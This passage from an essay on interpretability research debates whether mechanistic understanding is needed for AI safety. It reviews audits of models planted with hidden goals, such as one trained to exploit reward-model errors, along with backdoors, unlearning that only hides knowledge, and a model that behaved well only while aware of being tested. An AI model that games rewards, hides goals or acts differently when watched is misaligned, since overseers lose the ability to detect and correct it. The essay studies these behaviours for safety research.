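Leo Gao of OpenAI answered the DeepMind team four days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares working without a mechanistic explanation to debugging a program with print statements. Each printed message gives a small and possibly misleading clue, whereas a debugger shows what the program is doing and often reveals several false assumptions at once. The difference matters most when two hypotheses predict the same outward behaviour, for example that a model shares its developers' aims or that it is only pretending to. Gao also argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working, particularly on future models that differ from today's.

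He still thinks researchers should test their work. They can replace a model's activations with ones simulated from written explanations, or replace everything outside a circuit, and measure how much performance drops. By the strongest such measures he can think of, every existing technique scores "precisely zero". ARC's contest between deductive estimates and sampling is another test that doesn't depend on practical benefits.

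Gao cites OpenAI's work on sparse circuits as evidence of progress. The attention heads in the GPT-2 name circuit have 64 channels each, or 1,664 in total, while the sparse models needed about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviours of roughly similar complexity. The test of the sparse circuits was also somewhat stricter, because the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with averages over all the training text instead of over sentences of the same kind. Gao acknowledges that explaining a model trained to be legible is not the same as explaining an existing one.

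In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader asked whether Newton or Darwin could have said in advance how their theories would be useful, or would have got far if they had considered only plans that would bring benefits within ten years. More specifically, early usefulness is an unreliable guide because the benefits of understanding may arrive late. If a model can produce a dangerous answer by ten routes and researchers can explain and block nine, the model can still produce it by the tenth. A comparison with simpler methods at that stage would show no benefit, even though the researchers had done most of the work. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that this sort of competition preserves whichever methods improve the score, whether or not they led to any understanding.

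The DeepMind team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do. It thinks those who do should check after a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, whether they have found anything they can test. It also counts a correct prediction about an intervention as a proxy task. Gao wants predictions too, so they disagree less than the two titles suggest. They differ mainly over which predictions count. The DeepMind team would give little credit for showing that an autoencoder feature is "causally meaningful", and more for showing that a vector made from prompts about testing changes how often a model resorts to blackmail.

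Gao acknowledges that full understanding might be impossible. One reader of his essay argued that it is impossible, because models absorb much of the world's detail and no person could keep all of it in mind. Giving someone unlimited time to answer one question about a model at a time doesn't solve the problem, because a confident answer requires knowing that nothing elsewhere in the network would change it.

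### Terabytes into a paragraph

Hendrycks and Hiscott take this further in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They describe AI models as complex systems, whose behaviour comes from huge numbers of weak interactions and can't be explained by a few parts. Meteorologists don't follow individual molecules, and drivers often can't say why they chose a particular parking space. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might be a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, which is a compression of more than a billion to one. If such compression were possible, they argue, engineers could probably have built a much smaller model in the first place. A shorter explanation would also leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

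*The Limited Upside of Interpretability* had made the related argument that running a complex agent in an environment is generally the most efficient way to predict what it will do there.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, that handled one task, and those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly. A neuron in BERT seemed to have a clear meaning on one collection of sentences and a different one on another. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a classifier, hardly changed when researchers randomised some of the classifier's layers.

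The argument about compression is a strong objection to the hope of explaining a whole model briefly, but a much weaker objection to explaining particular behaviours. Many of a model's parameters may store facts, and a system for looking up facts can be simple even if the list of facts is enormous, as with a telephone directory. An explanation can also be useful when it is too long to hold in mind, because people can look up the part they need, as doctors do with a physiology textbook.

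The curve detectors are evidence for both sides. Olah rebuilt them with a short program, the kind of compression Hendrycks and Hiscott consider unlikely, but the handmade version missed some of the harder cases. The DeepMind team suspects this is typical. It thinks that networks have some legible structure that drives their main behaviour and a long tail of messy heuristics, and that interpretability has made little progress on the tail.

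The comparison with meteorology is less damaging than it looks, because weather forecasters do use a mechanism, the physics of moving air, heat and water, at a scale much larger than molecules. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which studies and alters patterns of activity across many neurons. These examples are a good argument for choosing larger parts, and Williams and colleagues had already argued that the right parts depend on the purpose of the explanation. Interpretability's record is also more mixed than Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest. Saliency maps concern the input and were never meant to identify a network's parts. Chris Potts, who dismissed Cammarata's argument that neurons are legible, defends the wider field in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He notes that the discovery of induction heads, which also appear in the GPT-2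 name circuit, led to better designs for another family of language models.

### How usefulness and correctness come apart

It is easy to control a network without explaining it. Suppose the score for a certain answer is w·h, where h is the network's internal state and w a fixed set of weights. Adding α times a direction v to the state changes the score by

α(w·v).

Any direction for which w·v is not zero will therefore raise or lower the score, even one that never varies when the network runs normally. The size of the change depends only on the computation after the intervention, so it isn't evidence of how the network usually computes h. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalls "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Claude that brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in unrelated conversations because researchers had amplified a feature for it.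 This was good evidence of what the feature does when amplified, but it didn't explain what normally determines the topics Claude brings up.

A correct explanation can also be useless. The account of how a network does modular addition by rotation is one of the best in the field, but we don't need it to add numbers modulo 113. If we required usefulness, we would reject this account and accept a useful steering vector that nobody understands. Usefulness is therefore a poor definition of a correct mechanism. It is better evidence of one when only someone who has the mechanism right can do the task, and researchers have tried to design tasks that come close to this.

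### Finding a hidden goal

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to have a hidden goal and challenged other researchers to find it. The goal was to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. For example, the model had learned from invented documents that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, and it added chocolate where it didn't belong.

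Four teams that did not know the goal had three days to investigate. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find it.

The successful teams used several methods, including sparse autoencoders, conversations with the model and searches of the training data. Amodei says that some of them used interpretability tools productively. But the teams that had the weights also had the data, so we can't tell from the result how much the weights contributed. The data included the documents that had created the goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* praises the exercise but notes that these documents were obviously suspicious, and that some solutions amounted to "a fancy semantic search" (a search for texts by meaning). If a goal arose by accident, auditors would have no such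 documents to find.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description. Training reduces the difference between the original and rebuilt activations. In an automated test that required investigating a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish, AI agents that could read these descriptions did better than agents with baseline methods, and they could succeed without the model's training data.

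This is better evidence that internal information helps, but it reveals little about mechanisms because the descriptions don't identify which parts of the model do what. Training also doesn't directly reward the descriptions for being true, and *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that the first copy can invent thoughts the model never had. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with other methods for this reason.

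Planted goals may also be unusually easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports that finetuning a model (training it further) on a narrow subject changes its activations in ways that clearly reflect that subject. Mixing ordinary text into the finetuning data largely removed these traces. An audit that succeeds only when the traces are present has detected a side effect of how the researchers planted the goal.

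### Neurons against simpler tools

Shone and Dunlap compared neurons with simpler tools and with trained ones for detecting harmful text and steering models' behaviour. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, using the passages that activated them most, automatic descriptions of them, and the words that the J-lens associated with their output. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered the models' behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

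Performing worse than a trained classifier is less of a failure for the neurons than it was for autoencoders, because the neurons needed no labelled examples or further training. It would be useful to know how many labelled examples the classifier needs to outperform the neurons. If it needed only ten, hardly anyone would need the neurons, but if it needed 10,000, they would be valuable for harms that are rare or new.

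Shone and Dunlap also looked for behaviours that researchers had trained into models. Some models had a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a certain trigger. Others misbehaved broadly after training on a narrow task, or had picked up a trait from another model's apparently unrelated output. Comparing each neuron before and after the extra training helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour from the weights. This method suits a company that wants to check what finetuning has changed. It would be harder to apply to a tendency that arose in the original training, because no earlier version has the same abilities without the tendency.

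### A fair comparison

A demonstration of usefulness needs to separate the contribution of the explanation from that of everything else the investigators had. Marks and colleagues' exercise could be extended by giving some teams only the weights and others only the training data, and by asking some teams in each group to avoid internal methods. The results might look like these invented success rates:

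| Methods allowed | Without training data | With training data |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations and ordinary searches | 20% | 60% |
| The same, plus internal methods | 50% | 65% |

Internal methods would then add 30 percentage points when the data were missing and only 5 when they were available. Both figures are informative, but someone who saw only the top left and bottom right cells would attribute most of the 45-point gain to internal methods.

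The teams would need equal time and computing power, and the people running the baselines would have to try as hard as the people promoting the new method. Some of the models should have no hidden goal, so that false alarms count against a method. To test whether the mechanistic explanation itself helped, some teams could receive the same tool with its neuron descriptions shuffled. If those teams did just as well, the descriptions didn't account for the success.

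### Showing that a tendency is absent

Amodei wants a "brain scan" for advanced models that would have a high probability of finding problems such as deception and power-seeking. He set Anthropic the goal that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". He also suggests that looking inside models might make it possible to block all jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get around a model's safeguards. When he wrote this, Anthropic had found about 30 million features in a medium-sized model, and he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts.

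Well-designed audits could support the claim that most problems can be detected, which is a claim about usefulness. The claim that a particular model has no harmful tendency is much stronger. Suppose one model in ten has a certain tendency, and an audit finds it in 80% of the models that have it and never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 models, 100 have the tendency and the audit misses 20 of them, so 920 models pass and about 2.2% of them have the tendency. Reducing that to 0.1% would require the audit to catch about 99.1% of the models with the tendency. To show with 95% confidence that the audit meets that standard, auditors would have to find around 330 planted tendencies without missing one, and the planted tendencies would have to be as hard to find as real ones.

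Two cases show that a test can wrongly suggest a model lacks a behaviour or some knowledge. Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misaligned behaviour until researchers interfered with its awareness of being tested. Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about hacking. The models did worse on questions about it, but most of the training methods appeared to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it, in some cases through a mechanism resembling a backdoor. In both cases, methods that examine a model's internals exposed the error, which is a strong argument for using them. But when these methods find nothing, that result could be misleading too.

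In a 2025 interview about the race to read AI minds, Nanda said he saw no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough to give the "robust guarantees" that some people want. Wiblin, who interviewed him, described a more modest hope of detecting 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time, with other techniques to fill the gaps. Repeating the checks would soon make up for occasional misses of a concept the method can detect, but it won't help if the harmful concept is among the 10% that the method never detects.

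A further difficulty, raised by a reader of *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, is that using interpretability tools to correct models creates pressure towards models whose faults the tools can't detect. An audit's past success rate would then overstate how well it works on the next model. Ruling out a tendency in a model would therefore require a limit on what the unexplained part of the network could do. Gross and colleagues found useful limits of this kind hard to prove even for tiny networks.
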